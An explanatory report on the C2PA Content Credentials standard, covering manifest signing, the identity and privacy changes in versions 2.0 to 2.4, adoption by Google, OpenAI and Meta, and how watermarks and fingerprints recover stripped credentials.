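# The C2PA Content Credentials Standard from Version 2.0 Onward

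## How Content Credentials work, and how Google, OpenAI and Meta joined

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body that publishes a voluntary, open technical standard for recording a digital file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The standard covers photographs, AI-generated pictures, video, audio and documents. Its records, known publicly as Content Credentials, are digitally signed and usually stored inside the file they describe.

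The coalition grew out of an alliance between five companies. McKay's *OpenAI Says DALL·E 3 to Adopt C2PA Standard for Image Metadata* lists them as Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes photo-verification tools. VentureBeat dates the founding to February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. The stated target at the time was disinformation and online fraud in general, and the standard still applies to cameras and photo editors as much as to image generators.

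Files have carried metadata such as the camera model, date and photographer's name for decades, but anyone with a free editor can rewrite those fields without leaving a trace. In version 2.0 of its specification, *Content Credentials*, published in January 2024, the C2PA coalition said there was no secure, standardised way to attach such information that works across platforms and shows tampering. Very little of the cryptography in C2PA's design is new. In a paper answering common questions about the design, C2PA (2025) explained that it had deliberately preferred existing standards, including the type of certificate that already secures websites and signed PDFs.

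### One image through the system

Suppose someone asks an AI image service for a picture of a lighthouse, and the service returns a JPEG. The specification calls the service a claim generator, meaning the hardware or software that produces the signed record. The record is called a manifest, the technical term for a single Content Credential.

A manifest contains assertions, each a labelled statement about the file. There are 20 standard kinds, according to C2PA's 2025 paper, and companies may define others under their own internet domain names. Every manifest must contain at least two assertions, a list of actions and a hard binding.

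For the lighthouse picture, the list of actions has one entry, "created". Its source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the value that marks a picture as the output of a generative model. The term comes from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC describes Google writing the same value into ordinary photo metadata, which lacks the protective signature that C2PA adds.

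That protection starts with the hard binding, which is a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash function turns any string of bytes into a short number of fixed length, usually 256 bits. Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same number. The hash is stored in the manifest, which is embedded in the JPEG, so the hash cannot cover the whole file. The hard binding therefore specifies an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes to skip both when computing the hash and when checking it later. Bytes inside the range can change without affecting the hash. C2PA defines five types of hard binding because a long video, a document made of several files and a camera with little memory cannot all use the method that suits a small JPEG.

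Next the service assembles the claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one. It signs the claim with a private key. The signature thus never touches the picture directly, and the protection runs along a chain:

picture bytes → hash stored in the hard binding → hash of the hard binding stored in the claim → signature over the claim

A forger who alters the lighthouse image must also change the stored hash to match. This changes the hard binding, so the claim's hash of the binding must change too, which invalidates the old signature. Signing the new claim under the same certificate requires the service's private key.

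The certificate links the key to a name. It follows the X.509 format, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. Since version 2.0, C2PA has accepted only X.509 certificates for signing and has required the claim generator to be the signer. Whether a checker trusts the certificate depends on a trust list, which is a published list of accepted certificate authorities.

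Certificates often expire while people still want to check a picture, so the service also requests a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside time authority that the signature existed at a given moment. Anyone checking the file years later can then see that it was signed while the certificate was valid. C2PA's documents are not quite consistent about whether a manifest needs a timestamp to stay valid. The introduction to version 2.0 describes a camera photograph whose manifest stays valid indefinitely, and mentions no timestamp. The 2025 paper gives a stricter account, which is the one to rely on. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires, and a late timestamp prevents this only if it is added before that date.

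Last, the service embeds the manifest in the JPEG. If the user later edits the lighthouse picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a second manifest and records the earlier picture as an "ingredient" of the new one. The newest manifest is the active one, and only its hash has to match the current file. An August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) showed this with a generated picture of a caterpillar to which a user had added a Santa hat. The credential named the app and the tool, and recorded the edit and the conversion to another file format. A manifest can also include the text prompt, as an "input" ingredient.

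### Three checks of the same picture

Software called a validator checks all this. It finds the active manifest, verifies the signature on the claim, and checks the timestamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. Then it recomputes the hash of each assertion, and finally the hash of the file.

If the lighthouse image is unaltered, every comparison matches. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for the company's checking service for developers, includes a sample response. It lists a credential as "detected", its state as "trusted", the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", and the time of generation to the second. "Trusted" is C2PA's top grade, above well-formed and valid, and means that the manifest is valid and its signer also traces back to a known trust list.

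Suppose someone then changes a single pixel with a program that doesn't support C2PA but leaves the manifest in place. The signature still verifies because the claim hasn't changed. The certificate is also still valid, and the assertions match their hashes. Only the final comparison fails, because the file's bytes no longer produce the hash stored in the hard binding, and the validator reports a mismatch. That result doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change matters, so saving the picture at slightly lower quality produces the same failure as adding a warship to the bay.

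In the third case, someone deletes the whole manifest. Taking a screenshot does this, as does uploading the file to a site that discards metadata. The picture looks the same, but the validator has no signature to verify and no hash to compare, so C2PA's cryptography cannot distinguish the file from one that never had a credential. OpenAI tells users of its public checker that a picture with no signal may still have come from OpenAI, since it may predate the company's use of credentials, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its metadata. An invisible watermark can sometimes supply the missing evidence of origin, but the manifest alone reveals tampering only if it is left in the file.

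A valid credential proves less than many viewers will assume. It shows who signed a record and that the protected parts of the file and the record have not changed since. It does not show that the record is true, because a signature on a false statement verifies just as well as one on a true statement. C2PA's 2025 paper disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is "true". Even an accurate record can accompany a misleading picture. If someone photographs a screen, the credential will correctly record that a camera took the photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* therefore includes a depth check to tell a solid subject from a flat display. OpenAI similarly warns that a positive result from its checker does not confirm that an image is accurate, unedited, legally owned or shown in its proper context, and does not identify the person who made it.

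### Three seats in seven months

The system needs companies both to write credentials and to read them. At the start of 2024, the coalition's steering committee consisted of Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, the advertising group Publicis, Sony and Truepic. Google, OpenAI and Meta all joined the coalition that year, each with a seat on the committee.

C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February that Google had joined, with YouTube included in the membership. Google agreed to help develop and promote the standard, but said only that it was "actively exploring" how to build Content Credentials into its own products.

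OpenAI, by contrast, was already attaching credentials when it joined the committee on 7 May 2024 (C2PA, 2024). Early that year it had announced that images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time, would carry C2PA metadata; by McKay's account, Meta had made a similar announcement earlier the same day. By May, the credentials covered images that people created or edited with DALL·E 3, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API. OpenAI promised to do the same for Sora, its video generator, once it was released to the public.

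On the day it joined, OpenAI also opened applications for researchers to test a classifier, a program that estimates from the picture alone whether DALL·E 3 made it. In internal tests, the classifier correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that no AI had made, but it also flagged between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' generators. Unlike a credential, the classifier can still be used on a screenshot of an image, but it returns only a probability, whereas a credential that is still intact gives a definite, signed answer.

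Meta joined last, on 5 September. In the announcement, C2PA (2024) described Meta as mainly a reader of credentials, using them to help decide which images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads should carry an AI label.

Those labels had already caused Meta trouble. In the spring of 2024 it began marking posts "Made with AI", relying partly on metadata that editing software writes into files. Photographers objected when the label appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed it to "AI info". The metadata was accurate in recording that an AI tool had been used, but Meta's first label didn't distinguish between images created by a generative model and images edited with a generative tool, which a manifest can record separately. The new label no longer implied that retouched photographs were fabricated, but it also tells viewers less, because the same words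 can appear on a photograph with a speck of dust removed and on an invented scene. Viewers have to tap the label for more detail.

### What the companies attach and read now

In September 2024, some months after Google took its C2PA seat, *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) set out the first plans for Google's products. Google Search would show C2PA information in its "About this image" panel, where users could learn whether an AI tool had created or edited a picture. Google's ad systems were starting to take in the metadata, and the company aimed to use it to help enforce its ad policies. For YouTube, Google was still exploring how to tell viewers that a camera had captured a video.

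All of that involved reading credentials. Google's most thorough effort at writing them came a year later with the Pixel 10 phone. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), the phone's camera app attaches a credential to every JPEG it takes, whether or not AI was used. It cites research on labelling, which found that if only synthetic pictures carry a label, people wrongly conclude that everything without one is real. Google would rather divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. The argument is good, but nearly every genuine photograph in existence still falls into the second group.

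Timestamps normally require a connection to a time authority. To timestamp pictures offline, the Pixel keeps its own clock, which the user cannot change, and signs timestamps itself. This works as long as the phone stays switched on. The phone also uses each signing key and certificate for only one picture. If it reused a key, anyone could link a photograph posted anonymously to another posted under the owner's name.

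In November 2025 Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that pictures from Nano Banana Pro, then Google's new image model, would carry C2PA metadata in the Gemini app, the Vertex AI developer platform and Google Ads. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* says this now applies to all images and videos that advertisers generate with Google Ads tools. At the time of the announcement, the Gemini app could check a picture only for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. It can now also read credentials, and according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* it summarises a file's composition, edit history and any AI involvement. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google (2026) said it was bringing the same check to Search and Chrome. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* adds that credentials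 would soon be added to video from Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones.

OpenAI's coverage is broader for images than for other media. OpenAI reported in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme and was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images. Supported images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API now carry both C2PA metadata and the watermark. Audio has carried the watermark since July 2026, but OpenAI lists no C2PA metadata for it. In October, the company extended its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI states that its public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools.

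Meta has mostly read C2PA data rather than written it. Instagram already checks uploads for this data, according to the May 2026 article *Google synthid c2pa content credentials ai labelling efforts*, and Google announced that month that Instagram would also start labelling pictures captured by a camera. This would reverse the approach of the 2024 label, which marked fakes. Meta did not answer questions for the article about which cameras would count or what the new label would look like.

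Other large companies have since joined the three on the steering committee. C2PA announced that Amazon joined on 12 September 2024, a week after Meta. TikTok joined as it introduced a set of measures on AI content, which it made public on 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Southern's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026) also reported the move. Governments have also begun to try the technology. In October 2026, Government Communications, the British government's communications service, announced in *Content Credentials* a trial on some of its own material.

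By February 2026, C2PA (2026) was reporting more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, which by then also covered live video and plain text. This figure doesn't measure what share of online pictures carry a credential or how many people ever open one, the numbers that would show whether the standard is working for the public.

Apple is the most conspicuous holdout. In September 2026 it announced the iPhone 18 Pro with a camera mode named Reference Image, which signs the pixel data at the sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it as a feature that he and his colleagues at the human-rights group WITNESS had been requesting from camera makers, including Apple, for more than a decade. But according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the finished picture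 comes from Apple's cloud with Apple's signature, so viewers have to trust Apple rather than the coalition's list of certificate authorities.

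## What versions 2.0 to 2.4 changed about signers and identity

Version 2.0 changed who may sign a Content Credential and removed the parts of the standard that named people. Later versions mostly refined those rules and extended the standard to more file types. imgkey, an anonymous online guide to image-provenance standards, lists 2.4 as the current version. The signing rules described below date from versions 2.0 to 2.3.

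| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | January 2024 | Drops named people; accepts only X.509 certificates; adds the C2PA Trust List; separates "created" from "gathered" assertions |
| 2.1 | September 2024 | Defines well-formed, valid and trusted manifests; requires checks on ingredients; adds a trust list for timestamp authorities; fixes publicly disclosed security flaws |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Clarifies the roles of signer and claim generator; limits the Trust List to certificates made for signing claims; adds an interface for finding stripped manifests |
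| 2.3 | December 2025 (document dated January 2026) | Covers live video and plain text; lets a manifest declare which version of the standard it follows |
| 2.4 | April 2026 | Current version |

### What version 2.0 removed

Before version 2.0, a manifest could describe people as well as machines. In the introduction to version 1.3, C2PA listed "authorship" among the subjects of assertions and allowed tools to add the Verifiable Credentials of the individuals involved. A Verifiable Credential is a signed digital statement about someone, such as a press association's statement that a photographer is a member, in a format standardized by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In version 2.0, C2PA removed "authorship" from the list of subjects and left the rest of the list unchanged.

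C2PA also removed Verifiable Credentials and the store inside the manifest that held them. It deleted the "actors" field, which had linked an action such as "created" or "edited" to whoever performed it, and took identified humans out of the metadata that describes each assertion. It also removed two entire assertions. One recorded endorsements and had been in the standard only since September 2022. The other let a creator state whether AI developers were allowed to mine a work for data or train models on it. Both express someone's approval or permission, which a camera or an editing program cannot give.

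C2PA called this a "philosophical change" and overstated it. In 2.0, it announced that the specification no longer referred to actors as humans or organisations. But the glossary in 2.0 defined an actor as "human or non-human" and gave the person using a camera as an example. In the version history published with 2.3, C2PA reworded the announcement to say only that 2.0 "reduces the use of the term 'actor'", though the same sentence adds that the term no longer represents humans and organisations. The 2.3 glossary still counts people as actors, and a note adds organisations. People still take part in the system, but the core standard has no field for naming them.

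*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a September 2025 technical review by the US research group World Privacy Forum, gives two reasons for the change. C2PA's drafters wanted to separate what they call "core technical provenance", meaning how a file was made, from who made it. They also wanted to avoid exposing creators who could be in danger if identified. The first reason is sound engineering, because a camera can record that its sensor captured a picture at a certain time but can't reliably identify who pressed the button.

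### What replaced it

Version 2.0 relied on X.509 certificates alone. It also required the claim generator to be the signer, which caused some confusion because a certificate usually names a company and the claim generator is a program. By version 2.3, C2PA had separated the two roles. The signer holds the private key, and the claim generator signs on the signer's behalf. For the AI-generated lighthouse picture in the previous section, the company that runs the image service is the signer and the service is the claim generator.

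Before version 2.0, validators relied on the trust lists their operators configured. They may still use those lists, but version 2.0 added a default, the C2PA Trust List, which covers certificate authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. Since version 2.2, a certificate counts under the Trust List only if it carries a marker showing that it is meant for signing C2PA claims. In 2023, version 1.3 had allowed certificates meant for signing documents as an alternative default.

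Version 2.0 also split the single list of assertions in a manifest's claim into two, separating what the signer vouches for from the rest. "Created" assertions are the signer's own statements, while "gathered" assertions are ones that the claim generator merely collected while assembling the claim. A camera's record that it captured a picture would be created, whereas a caption supplied by another program could be gathered. The signature covers both lists, so tampering with either can be detected.

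Version 2.3 allowed actions to be gathered as well, so an editing program can pass on another tool's description of an edit without vouching for it. The distinction is sensible, but it helps the public only if software displays it, because a viewer who sees one mark of approval for the whole record has no reason to suspect that the signer vouches for only part of it.

### A photographer who wants her name on a picture

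Under version 1.4, the last before 2.0, a freelance photographer's editing program could name her in the "actors" field and attach a Verifiable Credential from her press association. The signature on the claim covered her name along with the rest of the manifest.

In any 2.x version, a program signs with a certificate issued for it, and the core manifest records what the camera and the software did. The creator's name goes into a separate identity assertion with its own signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) defines that assertion in its own specification.

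A validator only has to support one version of the C2PA standard. If it finds a construct from a version it doesn't support, it may ignore that construct and process the rest of the manifest as if the construct weren't there. Newer software could therefore fail to show her name in older pictures where it was recorded under 1.4, even though the files haven't changed.

### How the identity assertion works

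The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) began work in February 2024, a month after C2PA published version 2.0, according to the World Privacy Forum. It approved the first version of its identity assertion on 9 September 2024. In March 2025 it moved into the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body for digital identity standards. The current version of the assertion is 1.3, and DIF (2026) reported its approval in August.

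The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), an October draft of version 1.1, sets out the procedure. The photographer's editing program first creates the ordinary assertions, including the hard binding, and inserts a placeholder to reserve space for the identity assertion. In a JPEG the manifest comes before the image data, so changing its length later would shift the bytes that the hard binding refers to.

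Next the program builds a "signer payload", a list of references to chosen assertions with a hash of each. The list must include the hard binding, which ties the photographer's statement to this picture. It can also include the "created" action, to show that she took the photograph. The payload can also give her a role, such as creator, editor or publisher. The holder of the identity credential then signs the payload. After checking that signature, the program replaces the placeholder with the finished assertion, fills any leftover space with zeros, and signs the whole claim with its own key.

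The manifest now has two signatures that cover different things:

identity signature → hard binding, "created" action, photographer's role

claim signature → all of the above, the identity assertion itself, and every other assertion

If the program adds location data that is not on the photographer's list, only the program's signature covers it. Several people can sign the same manifest in this way. Her photo editor could add an identity assertion for the cropping, and a news agency could add one that endorses hers by referring to it. CAWG warns against reading any of these signatures as proof of ownership. A signature should normally mean that the named person authorised or took part in making the file.

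Someone who wanted to put a photographer's name on a fake might copy her identity assertion from a real photograph into the fake's manifest. The copied assertion would still refer to the original photograph's hard binding, which differs from the one in the fake's manifest, so a validator would report a mismatch. Copying the original hard binding as well doesn't help, because its hash doesn't match the fake.

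The 2024 draft also had optional fields that let a signer specify who else was expected to sign. Version 1.3 removed the main one, "expected_countersigners", together with similar fields. DIF knew of no software that had implemented them.

### Who vouches for the photographer

A newspaper or other large organisation can obtain an X.509 certificate and sign identity assertions itself, but few freelancers have one. Version 1.1 of the identity assertion specification therefore introduced the identity claims aggregator, a service that checks a person's identity with outside providers and then signs on their behalf. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* described it as the most important addition in that version.

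In CAWG's example, the user first proves her identity to the aggregator. She asks to connect, and the aggregator sends a link or QR code, which she opens in a digital wallet on her phone or computer. The wallet shows the information the aggregator has requested. If she consents, the wallet sends the credentials, and the aggregator checks and stores them. She can repeat this to add other identities or renew old ones.

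After that, the aggregator can sign for each new picture. The editing program sends it the signer payload and a token that identifies the photographer's account. The aggregator returns a new credential that lists the identities it has verified and ties them to that payload. The program puts this credential where the photographer's own signature would otherwise go. The credential is a W3C Verifiable Credential, a technology that C2PA removed from its core standard in January 2024 and CAWG reintroduced before the end of the year.

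CAWG defines four kinds of verified identity: a government identity document, membership of an organisation, a social media account and an account such as a cryptocurrency wallet. These differ greatly in strength. For an identity document, the name in the assertion must exactly match the name on the document. For a social media account, the aggregator confirms only that the person controlled the account when it checked. Each entry gives the date of that check, which may be months before the picture was made.

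The weak point is the aggregator. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which publishes open-source software for C2PA, warns in *Using the CAWG identity assertion* that a valid signature proves only that whoever controls the issuer's identifier signed the credential. Anyone can create some types of identifier for free, so an attacker could create one and claim to be anybody. CAI's software therefore treats every aggregator as untrusted unless the operator has put it on a list of approved ones. CAI notes that the software can check aggregators' credentials but not create them.

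The C2PA Trust List can't be used to check the name attached to a photograph, because it covers only the certificates of hardware and software. CAWG settled on an interim trust model in November 2025, as DIF reported, but in August 2026 its members were still working on a registry of trusted issuers and a long-term plan for governing them. A validator can therefore determine whether the program that signed the flood photograph is trusted, but it has no shared basis for deciding whether to trust the name attached to it.

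### The privacy objections

Moving names into a separate specification did not satisfy the World Privacy Forum. Its basic objection is that companies building C2PA products can override the protections in the documents. C2PA advises companies to disclose what their products collect and to get creators' consent first, but it cannot make every company follow this guidance.

C2PA conceded the Forum's point by changing its wording between versions 2.0 and 2.3. In 2.0, it wrote that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether provenance data is included and which pieces. In 2.3, it only "strongly encouraged" implementers to let creators and publishers control whether "certain provenance data" is included. The later wording is more honest, since C2PA could never have guaranteed that control.

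The Forum also quotes *Harms Modelling*, C2PA's assessment of how its own technology could hurt people. It describes governments that issue digital certificates to all their citizens. If the law then required journalists to attach their identity to what they post, officials could use those certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. Separating CAWG from C2PA does little to reduce this threat, because a government could require the identity assertion as easily as it could have required the "actors" field.

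A manifest without a name can still identify someone, because it may contain GPS coordinates, the time, and details of the device. An election expert who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned that metadata could lead to a specific smartphone and its owner. The Pixel's single-use signing keys don't prevent location data from revealing where the photographer lives.

C2PA's main technical remedy is redaction, which removes an assertion from a manifest. CAWG gives the example of a human rights defender who films violence at a protest. The organisation that receives the footage decides that naming her would be dangerous and redacts her identity assertion before publishing. The Forum points out that software cannot redact assertions about actions, which C2PA considers essential to a file's history, and that the manifest must record that a redaction took place. If the label of the missing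 assertion also remains, anyone can see what type of information it held, so the published protest footage may reveal that somebody once attached an identity to it. C2PA's reason is that people and software need to judge whether the removal was acceptable.

The Forum's last concern is that people will distrust work that has no credentials. It cites a camera maker that planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected news organisations, under a separate licence. C2PA addresses a related problem in its September 2025 paper, where it argues that viewers can still rely on whoever signed the newest manifest even if a file's history has a gap. That helps a photographer whose old editing program dropped the record if she later uses one that can sign, but it doesn't help someone who has no such tool. The Forum overstates the problem, though, when it says the standard itself treats a file without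 a signed claim as untrustworthy. C2PA grades only manifests, so a file without one gets no grade. The danger is that platforms and their users will take a missing manifest as a reason for distrust.

### Well-formed, valid and trusted

C2PA introduced the grades "well-formed" and "valid" for manifests in version 2.0, then defined both, along with "trusted", in 2.1. A well-formed manifest has the structure that the specification requires. A valid manifest also passes the checks on its signature and contents. A trusted manifest, the grade in OpenAI's sample response, also has a signer who traces back to a trust list. Version 2.1 separately defined a "valid asset" to cover whether the file still matches its manifest.

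The most important distinction is between a valid manifest and a trusted one. Anybody can set up a private certificate authority and issue a certificate in the name of a famous newspaper. A manifest signed with that certificate can be valid, because the cryptographic checks work the same way for an impostor, but it cannot be trusted unless the authority is on a list that the validator uses. Since operators may add their own lists, two validators can reach different results for the same file. In version 2.3, C2PA let software record which trust list, and which version of it, was used to check an ingredient.

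For more than a year, outsiders could not tell how an authority got onto C2PA's list. The World Privacy Forum found that the list was temporary, that C2PA had not published its criteria, and that nobody outside knew who made the decisions. An interim application form asked for little more than a name, a product description and certificate details. C2PA acknowledges that, until recently, the list was unofficial and maintained internally.

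C2PA replaced this arrangement with a conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, too late for the Forum to review. The programme covers certificate authorities, products that create credentials and products that check them. All applicants must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that they meet its requirements. Certificate authorities must also follow a published certificate policy. The programme also governs the separate list of timestamp authorities. C2PA publishes the requirements and a list of the products that have passed, which addresses much of the Forum's complaint about secrecy.

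The requirements for a product that creates credentials cover the security of the content and assertions, the environment where the software runs, and the signing key. C2PA derived these requirements from its list of known threats and sorted them into assurance levels. Companies can choose how to meet them. Before issuing a certificate, the authority examines the product's design and the current security of its implementation. It then writes the assurance level into the certificate, where anyone checking a picture can take it into account. When Google launched the Pixel 10, it announced that the phone's camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined at the time.

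This is stricter than the system behind secure websites, where a certificate typically confirms who controls a domain but not how well the server is protected. It also favours companies with a finished product to submit. A photographer who uses an uncertified open-source editor can produce valid manifests, but they will not be trusted under C2PA's default list. The level in a certificate describes the product on the day of issue. If an attacker breaks into the device later, the certificate keeps its level until it expires or the authority revokes it. Some certified products have already failed security tests.

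## Recovering stripped credentials with watermarks and fingerprints

A trusted signature doesn't help viewers who never receive the manifest. Social media sites commonly resize and compress uploads, which breaks the hard binding, and they often drop the manifest as well. A file can also lose its manifest before upload. The Decoder, an AI news site, found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

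### What platforms do with credentials

The most direct test of uploads is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Its reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, including YouTube and LinkedIn, whose owners sit on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube warned viewers that the video was "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to open the video's description to see the warning. The test used one video, so it can't show how the platforms treat photographs.

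Larger tests have counted labels instead of surviving manifests. In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported the results of publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. A site can read a manifest, add a label and then delete the manifest, so these rates don't measure how many credentials survived.

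Mismatched formats caused many of the missing labels. IPTC explained that OpenAI and Google both put the AI marker in a C2PA manifest but follow different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's generator wrote the marker into ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn didn't read. Instagram seemed to read ordinary metadata and ignore C2PA, although an article two months later reported that it does check for C2PA data.

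Credentials are also rare to begin with. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the organisation's web crawler had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. That figure doesn't distinguish images that lost a manifest from the many that never had one.

### From a bare picture back to its manifest

C2PA's remedy for stripped credentials is the soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that ties a manifest to what the content looks or sounds like. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the pixels or the sound, which a detector can decode. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, so it adds nothing to the file. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it changes only slightly when the content is slightly altered. Durable Content Credentials combine a watermark and a fingerprint with a signed manifest and a stored copy of that manifest.

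To protect the AI-generated lighthouse picture's credentials, the image service follows the procedure in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*. It first embeds a watermark, which carries only a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest, because a watermark can hold very little data before it becomes visible. The service then computes a fingerprint and records it and the identifier in the manifest as soft-binding assertions, which also name the algorithms. Finally, it signs the manifest, embeds it in the file and puts a copy in an online store.

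The watermark has to be added before the hard binding is made, because it alters the pixels and would break an existing binding. It can also change the fingerprint. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested this with the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open fingerprint standard. For 62% of the test images, watermarking changed the ISCC code so much that it no longer matched the original. ISCC found only 19% of altered copies when the registry held codes for the unmarked originals, compared with 47% when it held codes for the marked versions.

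Suppose a website compresses the lighthouse picture and discards the manifest. When a viewer's software finds no manifest, it runs a watermark detector, which returns the identifier. The software looks up the watermark's algorithm on a list that C2PA maintains, then sends the identifier to a resolution service through a standard interface, the Soft Binding Resolution API. The service returns the stored manifest. If there is no watermark, the software can compute the picture's fingerprint and query the service for a close match.

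The software then checks the manifest's signature in the usual way. The Content Authenticity Initiative also compares the picture with the fingerprint in the recovered manifest. This can expose an identifier that the detector misread or that somebody copied from another picture.

In September 2026 C2PA's list had 53 algorithms, 44 for watermarks and nine for fingerprints. ISCC is the only fingerprint algorithm on the list that is an open standard covering several media. Most of the others are proprietary services, and one is an ordinary cryptographic hash, which recognises only exact copies. Under version 2.4, a soft binding "should" use a listed algorithm but does not have to. Stripping a file's credentials also removes the name of the algorithm that marked it, so a viewer's software has to try whichever detectors it has and will miss a mark that none of them can read.

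The stores also need someone to run them, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, calls for more research on whether to connect them through one central collection or a decentralised system. Some people, such as a photojournalist protecting a source, will want no stored copy, so they have to rely on the manifest staying in the file.

Soft bindings predate version 2.1, which is often credited with introducing them. The Content Authenticity Initiative states that the specification has always allowed them, and *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) described both hard and soft bindings in May of that year, four months before 2.1 came out. The confusion persisted in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), where Fairoze and colleagues still wrote that C2PA was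 considering the idea.

The 2.x versions have mostly added supporting features for soft bindings. Version 2.0 provided an action for recording that a program had watermarked a file. Version 2.2 added the resolution API and fields to help software recover a manifest, and version 2.3 added validation procedures and more specific watermarking actions.

### What a recovered manifest proves

A manifest recovered from the store can be authentic. Its signature verifies, and the signer's certificate may trace back to the C2PA Trust List. But its hard binding contains a hash of the file from before the website compressed it, so the hash no longer matches. Only an identifier decoded from the watermark, or a visual resemblance detected by fingerprinting, connects the manifest to the picture on the viewer's screen.

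If someone adds a warship to the lighthouse picture and the watermark survives, the software will recover the genuine manifest of the original picture, which has no warship. The C2PA specification therefore forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding.

Young and colleagues tried to work out when a checker can still be confident. They assumed that a company generates and signs a file in a secure cloud service, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links all three records. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after various attacks and errors. Twenty of these gave high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

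- The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and the hash matches.
- The file's watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

The second situation can arise when a website removes the manifest but leaves the picture data alone. If a site compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches and the recovered record drops to low confidence. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. This would prevent many errors, but it would also hide the recovered record after an ordinary upload to a site that re-encodes everything, which is the case soft bindings are supposed to solve. A clearly worded weaker result, such as "this resembles a picture with the following record", seems more useful to the public than no result, and Young and colleagues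 allow such results if tools keep them distinct.

### Watermarks and fingerprints compared

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance software company, made dozens of everyday changes to watermarked files, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text. They then checked whether the watermark or a fingerprint still led to the right record. The table gives the results for one pair of methods in each medium.

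| Medium | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% (TrustMark) | 61% (DINOv2) | 69% |
| Audio | 24% (AudioSeal) | 67% (Chromaprint) | 71% |
| Video | 92% (Video Seal) | 62% (ISCC) | 92% |

The video figure makes recovery look more reliable than it is, because the Video Seal test only required the decoded bits to be close enough to an identifier that the checker already expected. Someone with a stripped video doesn't know which identifier to expect. For images and audio, the watermark had to yield the exact identifier.

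The image methods overlapped heavily, so using both gained only seven percentage points. Neither survived large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, or being pasted into a screenshot template. The Content Authenticity Initiative lists surviving screenshots among a watermark's strengths, but survival depends on the watermark and the screenshot's contents. A watermark is much easier to read when the picture fills the frame than when an app's buttons and text surround it.

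**Removal.** The table covers routine changes, but a determined attacker can do more. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that an attacker can remove invisible pixel-level watermarks by regenerating the image. Fingerprints can't be removed because they aren't embedded in the image, but an attacker who knows the method can alter a picture until its fingerprint no longer matches. Using changes too small to see, the researchers did this to every image they tried, for every neural-network fingerprint they attacked directly. The smallest changes defeated PDQ, an older type of fingerprint developed by Meta, for only 22% of images, but somewhat larger ones defeated it for 97%.

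Public detectors add to the danger because an attacker can test altered copies until the mark disappears. Young and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or separate keys before a company makes its detector public. This caution conflicts with recovery, which works best when any viewer's software can read the mark.

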